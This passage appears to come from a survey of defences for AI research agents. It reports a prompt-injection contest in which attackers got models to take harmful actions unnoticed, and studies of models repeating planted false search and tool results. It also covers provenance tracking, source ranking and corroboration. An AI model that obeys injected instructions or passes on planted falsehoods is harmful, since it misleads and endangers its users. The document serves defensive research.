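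Most of the evidence on defences concerns injected instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to take harmful actions without the user noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even a 0.5% rate is a problem if attackers can keep trying, because 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success if they were independent.

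Newer models have since replaced the ones tested. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan ran such a competition six times between late 2025 and August 2026, in partnership with the UK AI Security Institute and major developers. Repeated testing is useful because attackers adapt, so a defence that stops last year's attacks may not stop new ones.

A model that never obeys injected instructions can still accept a false statement, because the statement contains no instruction. Warnings help only a little. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify suspicious results with further tool calls, the rate at which the models repeated false search results fell from 75.4% to 70.0%. Yang and colleagues also tried four training methods on three models, and only one method reduced the rate for all three, by at most 4.7 points.

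Software can limit the damage without relying on the model's judgment. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes tracking the origin of each value that goes into a sensitive tool call. A harness could then block a payment to an account number that came from a web page, even if text on the page had led the model to request it. This protects actions better than answers, because most research agents have to use figures from web pages.

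### Authority, ranking and corroboration

Suppose someone plants a page that falsely gives Q3 revenue as 260. The agent fetches it, the harness signs a receipt, and the evidence graph links the page to the claim that revenue grew 30%. Each step is authentic. A system like EG-VAR could mark the claim as Verified, since its proofs assume the source data is correct. A reader who sees the signature and the unbroken chain may trust the false figure more than an unsupported guess. Basu lists what a user trusts when an agent reports three emails about a deadline. The list includes that the agent called the email service and that the service returned three results, but not that the emails are true.

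Models may give extra weight to tools too. Yang and colleagues gave six models wrong arithmetic results, either through a tool call or from the user. The models repeated 40.2% of the wrong results from tools but only 1.8% of those from the user. The two conditions also differed in which tools the models could use. False search results showed no such gap, so the effect may be specific to calculation.

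Once somebody discovers the error, the same record shows which answers used the planted page. But the record can't reveal the error, so to detect it a system needs some reason to prefer one source to another.

One way to guard against wrong tool outputs is to rank sources, for example by preferring a company's audited accounts to an anonymous post. Showing the model a source label has little effect. Yang and colleagues attached the names Wikipedia, Reuters, Reddit and X to false search results and told models to take the source into account. The models repeated the false answer 71% to 72% of the time, whichever name they saw. Explicit reliability labels made slightly more difference, with rates of 70.3% for low reliability and 74.9% for high. A program that removes weak sources before the model reads them would be more dependable, but somebody has to write the ranking, and it doesn't help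 if the mistake is in the audited accounts.

Independent corroboration can also catch errors in good sources. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, and when both are wrong they give the same figure 10% of the time. They will agree on the correct figure 81% of the time and on a wrong one 0.1% of the time, so only about one agreed figure in 800 is wrong. If the second source copied the first, the agreed figure is wrong 10% of the time, as with a single source.

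It can be hard to establish that sources are independent. Zhan and colleagues describe invented references that are meant to look like independent sources. Asking a second agent may not provide independent confirmation either, because Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each reuse stored pages across models and customers. Two agents could therefore read the same outdated copy and appear to confirm each other.

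Private data may have no second publisher. Every lookup of the clerk's mistyped revenue figure returns the same wrong number. An agent could find the mistake only by comparing the table with separately created records, such as invoices or delivery notes, and only if it has a tool that can read them.
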